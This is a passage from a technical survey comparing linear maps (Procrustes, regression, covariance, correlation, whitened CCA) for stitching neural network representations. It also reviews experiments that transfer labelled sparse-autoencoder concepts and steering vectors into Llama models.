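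L(g(xW + b), label).

The receiver's own activations no longer appear in the objective. There is no closed-form solution, so training uses gradient descent.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of task-trained maps with direct matching. They took pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights and scored each hybrid by its accuracy relative to the receiver's. Task-trained maps came close to the receiver's accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20, a standard image network, and reached 80% of it at the worst layer. Least-squares maps did fairly well at many layers, but their accuracy collapsed at several others. Rotations were as accurate as least squares on later layers, so the extra freedom of regression did not improve accuracy there.

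The two kinds of training also favored different maps. Csiszárik and colleagues got the most stable results by starting task training from the least-squares map. During this training, the hybrid improved while R² fell. R² could only fall from its starting maximum, but the improvement shows that the closest map wasn't the most useful one. Task-trained maps also beat reduced-rank regression at ranks 4, 8 and 16, which is evidence that the directions with the most variance aren't always the ones the receiver uses.

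### Stitching networks that represent different things

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that two networks can form a working hybrid without representing the same information. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then trained a stitch to turn red into one digit, green into another and so on. The hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although none of its input images contained a digit. The digit network's own accuracy on digits was 99%.

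The source didn't have to be a network. Smith and colleagues generated random clusters of vectors, one cluster per class, and stitched them into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This failed at the two earliest points they tried, but accuracy reached 97% to 100% at the later ones, compared with 76% for the ImageNet network on real photographs. They also stitched an ImageNet network, without its final classifying layer, to the classifying layer of a network trained on birdsong. The hybrid classified photographs from ten classes with 88% accuracy. Accuracy was much lower when they joined the two networks at earlier points, at 15% to 25% for the first three.

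Smith and colleagues attribute this to the source vectors already being well clustered. This makes sense because a linear map can send any ten linearly independent vectors to any ten destinations. When the source has one tight cluster per class, the stitch only has to assign each cluster to an output, and what the receiver learned about digits or birds is irrelevant. Accuracy fell when they spread the clusters out.

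Paired regression can have this problem too, since someone could pair red patches with zeros and fit a map between them. Testing on concepts left out of the fit is a better safeguard, because a map fitted on nine arbitrary pairings can't predict the tenth. Smith and colleagues tested on new examples of the same classes, so the stitch had already learned where to map each class.

Task training can also produce a map whose outputs lead to the right answers but don't resemble natural activations, a problem that direct matching mostly avoids. In *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2025) stitched layers of a network to other layers of the same network. When they fed the output of ResNet-18's last block back in after the first block, the network kept essentially all its accuracy, but a detector trained to recognise normal activations could separate the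 stitched activations from the real ones perfectly.

As a basic check, Balogh and Jelasity tested whether each layer was most similar to itself. This held only 64% of the time in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer with task-trained stitching, but it always held with least-squares matching. The activations mapped by least squares also looked normal to the detector whenever the hybrid worked well. This is a good reason to prefer regression on paired activations for transferring a concept direction, because a steering vector should match the receiver's own representation of the concept, not merely change the output.

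*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can still be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. As a compromise, it trains the stitch so that the hybrid reproduces the receiver's internal activations from the join up to the layer before the output. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, instead learns a rotation for each network, with an overall scale, and requires information to transfer in both directions. Grant argues that an ordinary stitch, which runs only one way, can draw on source activity that does not affect the source network's own behaviour.

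## Covariance, correlation and whitening as maps

Procrustes and regression both start from the cross-covariance matrix M = XᵀY. Procrustes sets its singular values to 1, and regression multiplies it by the inverse of the source covariance. One can also use M itself as the map, without either step.

### The cross-covariance matrix as a map

Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the centred activations of the two networks on input i. For a source vector v,

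vM = (v·x₁)y₁ + … + (v·xₙ)yₙ.

The result is a sum of target activations, each weighted by how well the source activation for the same input matches v.

This is more sensible than it may look. Suppose the source is a sparse autoencoder and v selects a single feature, which equals 1 on a fraction p of the texts and 0 on the others. Then

vM = np(1 − p)(ȳ_on − ȳ_off),

where ȳ_on and ȳ_off are the target's mean activations on texts with and without the feature. Apart from its length, this is the usual difference-of-means steering vector, with the autoencoder's feature in place of human labels. Real features also vary in strength, so texts with stronger activations count more.

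M is also easy to compute because it requires no inverse or decomposition. For an autoencoder with 65,536 features and a model of width 4,096, M has about 268 million entries. Regression from the autoencoder to the model involves the autoencoder's covariance matrix, which has 4.3 billion entries.

The covariance map and Procrustes both maximise tr(WᵀM), but under different constraints on W. Procrustes requires W to be a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues note that if we fix only the total size ‖W‖ = 1, the maximum is ‖M‖, attained by W = M/‖M‖, the covariance map rescaled. This map puts most of its size into the few pairs of directions that vary together most strongly. If we instead fix ‖XW‖, the size of the mapped activations, the solution is a multiple of the regression map.

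The result is a bias toward high-variance directions, even when the two networks agree perfectly. If Y = XQ for some rotation Q, then

M = XᵀXQ = nCQ,

where C is the source's covariance matrix. The map multiplies each principal axis by its variance before rotating it. For example, suppose the source represents sentiment with a standard deviation of 3 and formality with a standard deviation of 1, and the target is an exact rotation of the source. The covariance map stretches sentiment nine times as much as formality. An equal mix of the two ends up 6 degrees from the target's sentiment direction instead of 45, so it is 39 degrees off.

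### Standardising each coordinate

The correlation map divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. If D_X and D_Y are diagonal matrices of the standard deviations in the two networks, then

W = D_X⁻¹ M D_Y⁻¹.

Dividing by n as well gives the ordinary correlations between source and target coordinates, which lie between −1 and 1. If sentiment and formality each have their own coordinate in both networks, this removes the bias completely, and the equal mix maps to the right direction.

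But the correction depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate both feature spaces by 45 degrees, every coordinate mixes sentiment and formality. Each coordinate then has variance 5, so dividing them all by √5 changes only the overall scale, and the mix is again 39 degrees off. Covariance, regression and Procrustes don't have this problem. If we rotate the source and refit any of the three, the same concept still maps to the same place.

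Kornblith and colleagues give a general reason why standardising coordinates one at a time cannot avoid this. Every invertible matrix is a rotation, then a rescaling of individual coordinates, then another rotation. A measure that is unchanged by rotations and by rescaling individual coordinates must therefore be unchanged by every invertible linear map. Standardising in a way that doesn't depend on the axes requires whitening the whole space.

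Dependence on the axes may be an advantage when the source is a sparse autoencoder, because its axes are supposed to be interpretable. Puri and colleagues treat each dimension of their Concept Atlas as one human-understandable concept and often combine several. Their query for "sleeping", for instance, weights 14 features equally. Under the covariance map, the most frequent or strongest features can dominate such a query. With on-off features, one that is active on 10% of texts gets about nine times the weight of one active on 1%, for the same difference in means. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation reduces this factor to about three. This is a plausible argument for correlation, but Puri and colleagues do not test it directly, as they could by rotating the atlas before computing the correlations.

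Before mapping a concept, they also rescale each column of W to length 1, so each target neuron's score is the cosine between the concept and that neuron's column. This cancels the division by D_Y, so their covariance and correlation maps differ only in how they treat the atlas features. The rescaling doesn't change their Procrustes map when the atlas is wider than the model, because the map's columns already have length 1.

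Puri and colleagues also compare Semantic Lens, which is closely related to the covariance map. Their simplified version averages the atlas activations over the k texts that most activate a target neuron. This is equivalent to computing XᵀY with X uncentred and each column of Y replaced by 1/k for that neuron's top k texts and 0 for the rest. The method therefore ignores how strongly the neuron responds to each of the top k texts, and how it responds to all the others.

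### Whitening and canonical correlation analysis

Write C_X = XᵀX/n and C_Y = YᵀY/n for the two covariance matrices. Multiplying the source activations by C_X^(−1/2) whitens them, which gives every direction variance 1 and leaves the coordinates uncorrelated. After whitening both networks, the cross-covariance matrix becomes

K = C_X^(−1/2) (M/n) C_Y^(−1/2) = F diag(ρ₁, …, ρ_d) Gᵀ,

where the last expression is its singular value decomposition.

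The numbers ρᵢ are the *canonical correlations*, which lie between 0 and 1. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, finds the pair of directions, one in each network, along which the activations are most strongly correlated. It then finds the next best pair whose activations are uncorrelated with the earlier ones in the same network, and so on. The decomposition of K gives all these pairs at once. CCA maps both networks into a shared whitened space, and mapping from that space to the target's feature space requires undoing the target's whitening.

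The canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible linear change to either network, so they don't depend on the choice of coordinates. This invariance is a problem when there are few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if the activations have full rank and each layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs, every similarity measure with this invariance gives the same score for any pair of networks. CCA would give a perfect score to two such networks even if they had nothing in common.

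They also argue that the variances carry useful information, because networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components. To test this, they trained ten small image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights and tried to match each layer to the corresponding layer of another network. Matching by mean canonical correlation found the right layer 1.4% of the time, while matching by linear CKA, which gives high-variance directions more weight, found it 99.3% of the time. CCA did much better on Transformer encoders trained to translate, with accuracies from 85% to 95% depending on where in the layer the activations came from. These are tests of similarity scores, so they are only indirect evidence about maps.

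The *whitened rotation*, or whiten-rotate-recolour map, turns CCA into a map between the original feature spaces:

W = C_X^(−1/2) FGᵀ C_Y^(1/2).

This map whitens the source, rotates it to match the whitened target, and gives the result the target's variances. When both covariance matrices are invertible, the mapped activations have exactly the target's covariance matrix. The map can therefore handle the case that Procrustes cannot, in which sentiment has the larger spread in one network and formality in the other.

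Regression has almost the same formula. Substituting the definition of K gives

(XᵀX)⁻¹M = C_X^(−1/2) F diag(ρ₁, …, ρ_d) Gᵀ C_Y^(1/2),

so the only difference is that regression multiplies each matched pair of directions by its canonical correlation. This factor accounts for the shrinkage that source noise causes in regression. In the earlier example, regression shrank two axes to 0.94 and 0.50 of their proper length. If the target is as noisy as the source, these factors are exactly the canonical correlations. The whitened rotation leaves them out and recovers the true rotation.

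This works because both networks are equally noisy. If the target had no noise, the whitened rotation would shrink the second axis to 0.71 of its proper length. That is still better than regression's 0.50, but whitening alone does not separate variance due to shared signal from variance due to noise.

### The same steps in word translation

The idea of breaking these maps into steps comes from research on translation. *Generalizing and Improving Bilingual Word Embedding Mappings with a Multi-Step Framework* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) compares methods that align word vectors from two languages using a bilingual dictionary, and shows that regression, CCA and orthogonal methods all contain the same rotation step. The methods differ in whether they whiten the vectors first, re-weight the matched directions by their canonical correlations, and restore the original variances afterwards.

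They then tested the steps separately. They fitted maps from English to Italian, German, Finnish and Spanish on 5,000 word pairs each and measured how often the nearest target word was a correct translation. Whitening both languages without restoring the variances cost 7 to 9 percentage points compared with a plain rotation. Recolouring with the target's variances, which gives the whitened rotation above, still left accuracy 1 to 5 points below the plain rotation. (For steering language models, by contrast, Murphy and Brostow get better results from a whitened rotation than from a plain one.)

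Artetxe and colleagues preferred to restore each language's own variances. Without re-weighting, the whitening then cancels out of the final map, leaving the rotation FGᵀ applied to the original vectors. Unlike the Procrustes rotation, FGᵀ is computed from whitened data, so low-variance directions influence it as much as high-variance ones. It was slightly more accurate than Procrustes for three of the four language pairs and about one point less accurate for Finnish.

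Re-weighting helped more, adding 2 to 5 points, but only on the target side. On the source side it reduced accuracy slightly, even though the inner products are the same either way. Artetxe and colleagues attribute the difference to cosine similarity, which also divides by the lengths of the candidate word vectors. Those lengths reflect the weights only when the weights are on the target side. A follow-up, *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018), weights each side by the square root of the canonical correlations, so that the method works the same way in both directions.

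### The maps as treatments of M

Each of these maps is computed from M in a different way. In the table, M = UΣVᵀ as before, and the last two columns show whether the map recovers the true relation when the data are noiseless, the widths are equal and the covariance matrices are invertible.

| Map | Formula for W | What it does to M | Recovers an exact rotation? | Recovers any invertible linear map? |
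|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | UΣVᵀ | Keeps the singular values | Only if all variances are equal | No |
| Correlation | D_X⁻¹ M D_Y⁻¹ | Standardises each coordinate | Only in special cases | No |
| Procrustes | UVᵀ | Sets the singular values to 1 | Yes | No |
| Regression | (XᵀX)⁻¹M | Divides by the source covariance | Yes | Yes |
| Whitened rotation | C_X^(−1/2) FGᵀ C_Y^(1/2) | Equalises both sides, rotates, restores the target's variances | Yes | Yes |

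In the covariance and correlation rows, "recovers" means "recovers up to an overall scale". The special cases for correlation include uncorrelated coordinates that the rotation only reorders.

Ridge regression connects regression to covariance. Multiplying its solution by the penalty λ gives

λ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹M = (I + XᵀX/λ)⁻¹M,

which tends to M as λ grows. A heavily penalised regression is therefore approximately a scaled-down covariance map and has the same bias toward high-variance directions.

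The Procrustes rotation is also contained in this limit. Any square matrix M can be written as

M = (UVᵀ)(VΣVᵀ),

a rotation followed by a stretch, and when M is invertible the rotation is unique. Scaling M by 1/λ changes only the stretch. Murphy and Brostow use this to explain why ridge and Procrustes can behave similarly when data are scarce. For their maps from image classifiers to language models, cross-validation chose penalties close to the limit, and extending the search to an infinite penalty made almost no difference to steering.

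Whitening has a similar adjustable version. Murphy and Brostow replace each covariance matrix C with

(1 − η)C + ηcI,

where c is the average variance of the coordinates. With η = 0 the map is the full whitened rotation, and with η = 1 it is the plain Procrustes rotation, apart from scale. They choose η on held-out words. Intermediate values correct large differences in variance without dividing by the tiny variances of poorly measured directions.

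A related method, the *canonical ridge*, adds a constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix before CCA. Kornblith and colleagues consider it less useful for measuring similarity, because the score then depends on the constants. They accept that well-chosen constants would improve a map's performance on new data, which matters more for mapping features.

### A worked example

The following four pairs are small enough to calculate every map by hand.

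| Source X | Target Y |
|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The target is the source rotated by a quarter turn, with a disturbance added to the last two rows, which would otherwise be (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). If the disturbance is just noise, the correct map sends the first source axis (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the second (0, 1) to (−1, 0).

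Both matrices are already centred. M has rows (0, 8) and (−0.5, 0.5), and XᵀX is diagonal with entries 8 and 0.5. Regression divides the first row of M by 8 and the second by 0.5, which gives (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The correlation map also uses the sums of squares of the target's coordinates, which are 0.5 and 8.5. Its first row is (0, 8/√(8 × 8.5)) = (0, 0.97), and its second is (−0.5/√(0.5 × 0.5), 0.5/√(0.5 × 8.5)) = (−1, 0.24).

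M has singular values of about 8.02 and 0.50. Setting them to 1 gives the Procrustes rotation, with rows (0.06, 1.00) and (−1.00, 0.06). The target is an exact linear function of the source, so both canonical correlations equal 1. Regression differs from the whitened rotation only in scaling by these correlations, so the two maps are identical here.

| Map | First axis maps to | Second axis maps to | Error in second axis's direction | Squared error |
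|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | (0, 8) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 45° | 0.88 |
| Correlation | (0, 0.97) | (−1, 0.24) | 14° | 0.28 |
| Regression | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 45° | 0 |
| Whitened rotation | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 45° | 0 |
| Procrustes | (0.06, 1.00) | (−1.00, 0.06) | 3.4° | 0.47 |

Each squared error is computed after scaling the map by the single factor that fits best, because covariance and correlation maps have no natural scale. Regression fits the four pairs perfectly but sends the second axis 45 degrees away from the correct direction. Procrustes fits the pairs less well but gets much closer to the underlying quarter turn, which itself has a squared error of 0.50.

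Procrustes does well because its two output directions must be perpendicular. The first axis has 94% of the source's variance and largely determines the angle of the rotation, which also fixes the second axis. The same constraint leaves the first axis 3.4 degrees off too, although its data contain no disturbance. Regression estimates the two axes separately, so the data for the first cannot correct the estimate of the second.

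Ridge shrinks the two rows of the regression matrix by different amounts but doesn't change their directions, so the second axis stays 45 degrees off for every λ. Replacing the regression matrix with its nearest rotation after fitting reduces the error to 27 degrees, compared with 3.4 degrees for Procrustes, which imposes the rotation constraint during the fit. As λ grows, the rotation nearest to the ridge matrix approaches the Procrustes rotation.

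Adjusting the whitening helps. With η = 0.5, the second axis is about 13 degrees off. Using the fully whitened rotation FGᵀ without recolouring, as Artetxe and colleagues do, gives an error of 11 degrees. The disturbed axis has more influence on this rotation than on the Procrustes rotation because whitening gives both axes the same variance.

The figures for covariance and correlation depend on how the maps are rescaled afterwards. Rescaling each column to length 1, as Puri and colleagues do, reduces covariance's error on the second axis from 45 degrees to under 4, while correlation's stays at 14. Covariance's error falls because the quarter turn happens to send the second axis exactly onto a target coordinate. Correlation's 14 degrees also depends on leaving the result in standardised units. Standardising the source and then restoring the target's original units would recover the regression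 map, because the source coordinates here are uncorrelated.

A two-dimensional example also makes Procrustes look better than it would in a larger space. Once an orthogonal map of the plane has placed one axis, the other can only point in one of two opposite directions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, placing the 100 highest-variance axes leaves the remaining 3,996 free to rotate among themselves. If the data provide poor evidence about those axes, the orthogonality constraint can't determine where each one should go.

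### If the disturbance is real

The four pairs don't prove that the disturbance is noise. For example, the first source axis may be sentiment and the second sarcasm, with the target representing sarcasm partly along its own sentiment direction. The second source axis should then map to (−1, 1), which is exactly where regression puts it. Procrustes maps that axis 42 degrees off, and correlation maps it 31 degrees off. Covariance gets the second axis right but still gives the first far too much weight, so it maps an equal mix of the two source axes 23 degrees off.

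More data could show where the disturbance comes from. If it comes from something in the target unrelated to the source, it will tend to average out over many more texts that vary along the second axis, and regression will move toward (−1, 0). If it comes from a real difference in how the networks represent sarcasm, regression will stay at (−1, 1). In that case, more pairs of the same kind would not correct Procrustes, because no rotation can send two perpendicular axes to directions 45 degrees apart. The error would be hard to notice from its R² of 0.95.

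## Carrying labelled concepts into an unlabelled language model

Atlas-Alignment has the fullest comparison of these maps on real language models. Puri and colleagues mapped the labelled features of one SAE into models that had no labelled features, using covariance, correlation, linear regression, Procrustes and a method called Semantic Lens on the same data. Procrustes did best on most of the tests, often by a wide margin. It's harder to say whether this was because it is a rotation, since the methods also differed in other ways.

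### Building and querying the atlas

The two labelled SAEs, or concept atlases, come from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Both take activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B as input. The smaller has 16,384 features, of which about 71 are active on an average token, and the larger has 65,536, of which about 114 are active.

The unlabelled models are three variants of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and one trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A later version of the paper adds GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and Ministral. The targets in each Llama layer are the 14,336 neurons of the MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately. Gemma and Llama process the same sentences, which average 30 tokens and come from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Max-pooling then reduces each sentence to one row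 of numbers per model.

A *concept query* is a vector with one entry for each atlas feature. The simplest way to write one is to search the labels, then set the relevant features to 1 and the rest to 0. An embedding model can do the search. You can also build a query by running example texts through Gemma and averaging the atlas activations.

The map W has one column per Llama neuron, and each neuron's score is the cosine between its column and the query. Sorting by score gives a way to search the neurons. For the chess feature, the top neuron in layer 3 of the base model responds strongly to a sentence about White's "tactical blow" and the moves that follow.

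The same list of scores is also a steering vector. Puri and colleagues multiply it by a strength λ, add it to Llama's activations, and rescale the result to the activations' original length. Steering with a query for dogs and cats changed a joke about a scarecrow into one about a cat who joins a band to be the "purr-cussionist". Queries with a single feature often made the model repeat itself, so the researchers combined several related features.

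### Semantic Lens

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a neuron using the images that activate it most and a model that connects images to language. Puri and colleagues use a simplified version for text, in which a Llama neuron's column is the average atlas activation over the k sentences that activate the neuron most.

If a neuron's top sentences are mostly about chess, the average will be high on the atlas's chess features. It will also be high on features that are active in nearly all English text, because the method doesn't subtract the overall average. This makes the columns of unrelated neurons look too similar.

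### Picking out the right sentences

The first test uses 100 randomly chosen atlas features. Puri and colleagues map each one into Llama separately, then rank the 500,000 test sentences by how well Llama's activations match the mapped vector. A good map puts the correct sentences, those that activate the original Gemma feature, at the top. Besides AUROC, they report average precision (AP). To compute AP, they take the share of correct sentences among those ranked down to and including each correct sentence, then average those shares. A random ranking has an AP of 0.046.

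| Map | AUROC | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.72–0.77 | 0.13–0.17 |
| Semantic Lens | 0.70–0.78 | 0.10–0.19 |
| Correlation | 0.76–0.82 | 0.15–0.24 |
| Covariance | 0.76–0.82 | 0.15–0.24 |
| Procrustes | 0.80–0.86 | 0.36–0.49 |

The ranges cover five layers in each of the three Llama models. Procrustes has the highest score in all 15 cases, although the models are so closely related that the cases are far from independent. Its AUROC is only 0.02 to 0.06 above covariance's, but its AP is about twice as high. Covariance therefore separates the sentences reasonably well overall but puts too many wrong ones at the very top of its ranking.

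Covariance and correlation score almost the same. This was likely because, when a query contains one feature, dividing that feature by its standard deviation multiplies every neuron's score by the same number. Only the column lengths used in the cosines still differ, so this test provides little evidence about whether standardising helps.

### Picking out the right neuron

In the second test, Puri and colleagues search for known neurons in layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama. They start from neurons that already have reliable descriptions and generate 20 texts for each. They keep only the 454 neurons whose texts activate them more than any other neuron. For each of these, they average the atlas activations over its 20 texts to make a query, then check how highly the right neuron ranks.

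The reported metrics are mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and mean predicted probability (MPP). MPP is the average probability given to the right neuron after the scores are standardised and passed through a softmax. It increases as the right neuron's score rises further above the others, whereas MRR depends only on that neuron's rank.

| Map | MRR, smaller atlas | MPP, smaller atlas | MRR, larger atlas | MPP, larger atlas |
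|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Covariance | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Semantic Lens | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The paper gives random baselines of 0.0147 for MRR and 0.0022 for MPP, which are the values for guessing among 454 candidates. The scores therefore appear to measure how well each map finds the right neuron among the 454 selected ones, which is easier than searching all 14,336 neurons in the layer.

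Semantic Lens does surprisingly well on MRR, given its poor results on the first test. This is probably because the query in the second test is an average of atlas activations over texts that excite the neuron, and Semantic Lens builds the neuron's column in almost the same way.

Procrustes's lead on MPP comes partly from the rotation constraint. The columns of a rotation matrix are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared cosines between a query and all the neurons can't add up to more than 1. If the right neuron has a cosine of 0.5, the squared cosines of the other 453 add up to at most 0.75, so their typical cosine is 0.04 or less and the right neuron stands out clearly. The other maps allow hundreds of neurons to have nearly the same column, and therefore nearly the same score. However, the constraint doesn't determine which neuron gets the high score, so the MRR of 0.97 is a real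 success.

Correlation beats covariance on this test, as one would expect when the queries combine many features.

### Steering Llama with atlas concepts

In the first steering experiment, Puri and colleagues built queries for ten concepts, such as gardening and video games, by choosing atlas features with relevant labels. Llama continued 16 short prompts at several steering strengths, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. The score is again the largest rise at any strength, out of 100.

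Procrustes did best in layer 30, scoring 32.6 for the base model and 31.0 for the instruction-tuned one, while no other map scored above 12.1. Steering all five layers at once gave scores of 31.4 and 41.8 with Procrustes, and at most 13.0 and 12.2 with any other map.

In layers 3 to 25, no map had much effect. The highest score was 9.0, while random vectors scored up to 5.0. Procrustes scored highest in only three of these eight tests, and in layer 19 of the instruction-tuned model it scored the same as a random vector. I wouldn't read much into the order of the maps here, because with ten concepts and 16 prompts each, one extra successful text can move the average by about 0.6 points.

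Puri and colleagues concluded that atlas steering works mainly in the final layers, but their later experiment is evidence against this. They had GPT-4o mini write 136 to 171 texts for each of the same ten concepts. For each concept, they took the mean last-token activation on its texts and subtracted the mean on the other concepts' texts. They did this in the instruction-tuned Llama to get a native steering vector, and in the atlas to get a vector to map.

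| Layer | Native | Procrustes | Correlation | Covariance | Semantic Lens | Regression | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

Procrustes keeps 85% of the native effect on average across the layers, and in layer 3 it slightly outperforms the native vector. Correlation, the next best map, keeps 30%.

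In layer 12, Procrustes scored 6.4 with the hand-picked features and 38.4 with the vector computed from texts. Both experiments used the same model, atlas and concepts, so the hand-picked queries were probably the main problem in the middle layers, although other settings may have changed. The vector computed from texts weights each feature by how much the concept changes it, whereas a hand-picked query weights all chosen features equally. The vector also includes features that nobody would have picked from the labels.

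Using texts removes the main advantage of the atlas, though. If you already have 150 texts about gardening, you can compute the native vector directly and get a better result on average.

### What else differed between the maps

The paper's formulas centre the activations for covariance and correlation but not for regression or Procrustes. Only Procrustes rescales each sentence's activations to length 1.

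This could matter a lot because of max-pooling. The sentences range from 2 to 391 characters, and a longer sentence gives each feature and neuron more chances to reach a high value. Nearly all features and neurons in both models will therefore rise with sentence length, so they will covary even when they are otherwise unrelated. Rescaling the rows should remove part of this effect. Procrustes also limits it by setting all the singular values to 1, so a pattern shared by every neuron counts no more than any other. Running covariance on the rescaled rows would show how much of the gap comes from preparation alone.

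Regression was at a different disadvantage because Puri and colleagues used plain least squares with no ridge penalty. SAE features vary enormously in how often they occur, and least squares gives the rare ones noisy coefficients, which a ridge penalty would shrink. If two features are equally strong when active, but one is active in 50,000 of the 500,000 sentences and the other in 10, the error in the rarer feature's coefficient is about 70 times larger. Taking cosines makes this worse because it divides each neuron's score by the length of its whole column, and a few noisy coefficients can account for most of that length.

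Regression can do better than this. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, fitted ridge maps from several language models to Llama-3.2-3B, using standardised activations at the last token. For the models they went on to use, the map found the right partner among 4,096 candidates at least 90% of the time. In the Atlas-Alignment test, regression was close to chance among 454 candidates. The tasks differ because Kim and colleagues matched whole activations rather than sparse features, but the contrast suggests that the poor Atlas-Alignment result isn't due to a general weakness of regression.

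Even with a penalty, a regression map may still do worse than a rotation. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares Procrustes with a ridge-penalised affine map on 36 pairs of languages. For every pair, Procrustes retrieved the right match more often, by 11 percentage points on average, even though the affine map had the lower squared error. For steering, the evidence leans slightly against rotation. When Murphy and Brostow mapped from image classifiers to language models, the rotation kept 85% of the effect of a well-tuned ridge map. Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues align three or more models at once in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, and also find that a strict rotation isn't the best choice.

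The first steering experiment used the same strengths for every map (λ at 1, 10 and 50, in both directions), even though the maps can produce steering vectors of very different lengths. Because the columns of the Procrustes map are perpendicular, its steering vector can't be longer than 1, while the other maps' vectors can in principle be as long as √14,336, or about 120. A strength of 10 may therefore steer weakly with Procrustes and very strongly with covariance. Taking the best score over all the strengths helps, but the strengths are so far apart that a map's best one could easily fall between them. Rescaling every vector to the same length first would fix this.

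### Pooling, sparsity and width

Max-pooling also removes much of the sparsity that makes an SAE useful. About 0.4% of the smaller atlas's features are active on a single token. The random AP of 0.046 implies that the tested features are active in about 4.6% of sentences, which would mean roughly 750 active features per sentence if they are typical. In a sentence about a dog in Paris, the dog and Paris features then appear to occur together, even though they respond to different words. Max-pooling also hides large negative activations, which MLP neurons in Llama can have. If a neuron responded to chess by going strongly negative, the pooled data would not show it.

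Sparse features shouldn't be bad for regression in themselves. Networks often pack several features into the same neurons (superposition), and Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, find that separating these features makes vision networks match each other better under linear regression. This is another reason to suspect the pooling and the missing penalty rather than the sparsity.

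Both atlases are wider than the Llama layers, so Procrustes must map some atlas directions to zero. For the larger atlas, it discards at least 51,200 of 65,536 dimensions. Retrieval was as good as with the smaller atlas, so the discarded dimensions evidently matter little for telling these 454 neurons apart. Retrieval could be worse for concepts that depend on a few rare features.

### Can the labels be trusted?

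A map can't correct a wrong label, and Puri and colleagues rely on automatic labels. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests such labels on Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Features with labels about meaning failed to respond to that meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in English. They also failed more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the words were identical.

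An atlas would pass this problem on to every model mapped to it. For example, a search for neurons about deception might find the ones that respond to deception in English and miss the rest, and the user couldn't tell from the results. The neuron-finding test wouldn't reveal this because its queries come from texts, not atlas labels.

### Other ways to share one set of labels

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) train one SAE on four language models together, each with about a billion parameters. They object that atlas methods reuse labels without checking whether the models really share the features. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a feature with a given number is meant to represent the same concept in all four. The shared SAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs do. For all twelve ordered pairs of models, it also reconstructs one model's activations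 from the other's better than the best affine map between the raw activations. New models can join later without any change to the existing features or labels, but each needs a trained encoder and decoder, whereas Atlas-Alignment needs one matrix with a closed-form solution.

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much a shared set of features can leave out. It connects CLIP's image encoder to an existing shared SAE through a single linear layer. The full system reaches an R² of 0.83, but the shared features alone reach only about 0.5, and a CLIP-specific decoder accounts for the rest.

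The program that writes the labels can also be shared between models. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model to describe SAE features, then uses adapters to feed it features from smaller models. This worked better for a 1-billion-parameter model than a describer trained on that model's own features, but brought no improvement for a 4-billion-parameter model.

Some pairs of models may not be compatible enough for these methods. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transfers SAEs, probes and steering vectors with affine maps, but only between models of the same family with the same tokenizer. When Kim and colleagues screened models from different families, the ridge map found the right partner at least 90% of the time in some cases and at most 5% of the time in the rest. Their check needs only unlabelled text and a closed-form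 fit, so it would be an easy first step before trusting an atlas on a new model.

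## Finding the matching word, sentence, face or brain response

Retrieval tests a map on whole items instead of labelled concepts. It checks whether the target vector nearest to a mapped item belongs to the same item. The items can be words and their translations, photographs of faces, or brain scans of people looking at a picture. A rotation is often more accurate than regression on this test, even when regression has the lower squared error, but in some experiments regression is much more accurate.

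### Translating words

Word vectors place words that occur in similar contexts close together. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Quoc Le and Ilya Sutskever found that this arrangement is similar across languages. Diallo and Fürnkranz (2022) note in *Unsupervised Alignment of Distributional Word Embeddings* that this held even for English and Vietnamese. Mikolov and colleagues used least squares to fit a linear map between the vectors of word pairs from a bilingual dictionary. To translate a new word, they mapped its vector and looked for the nearest word in the other language.

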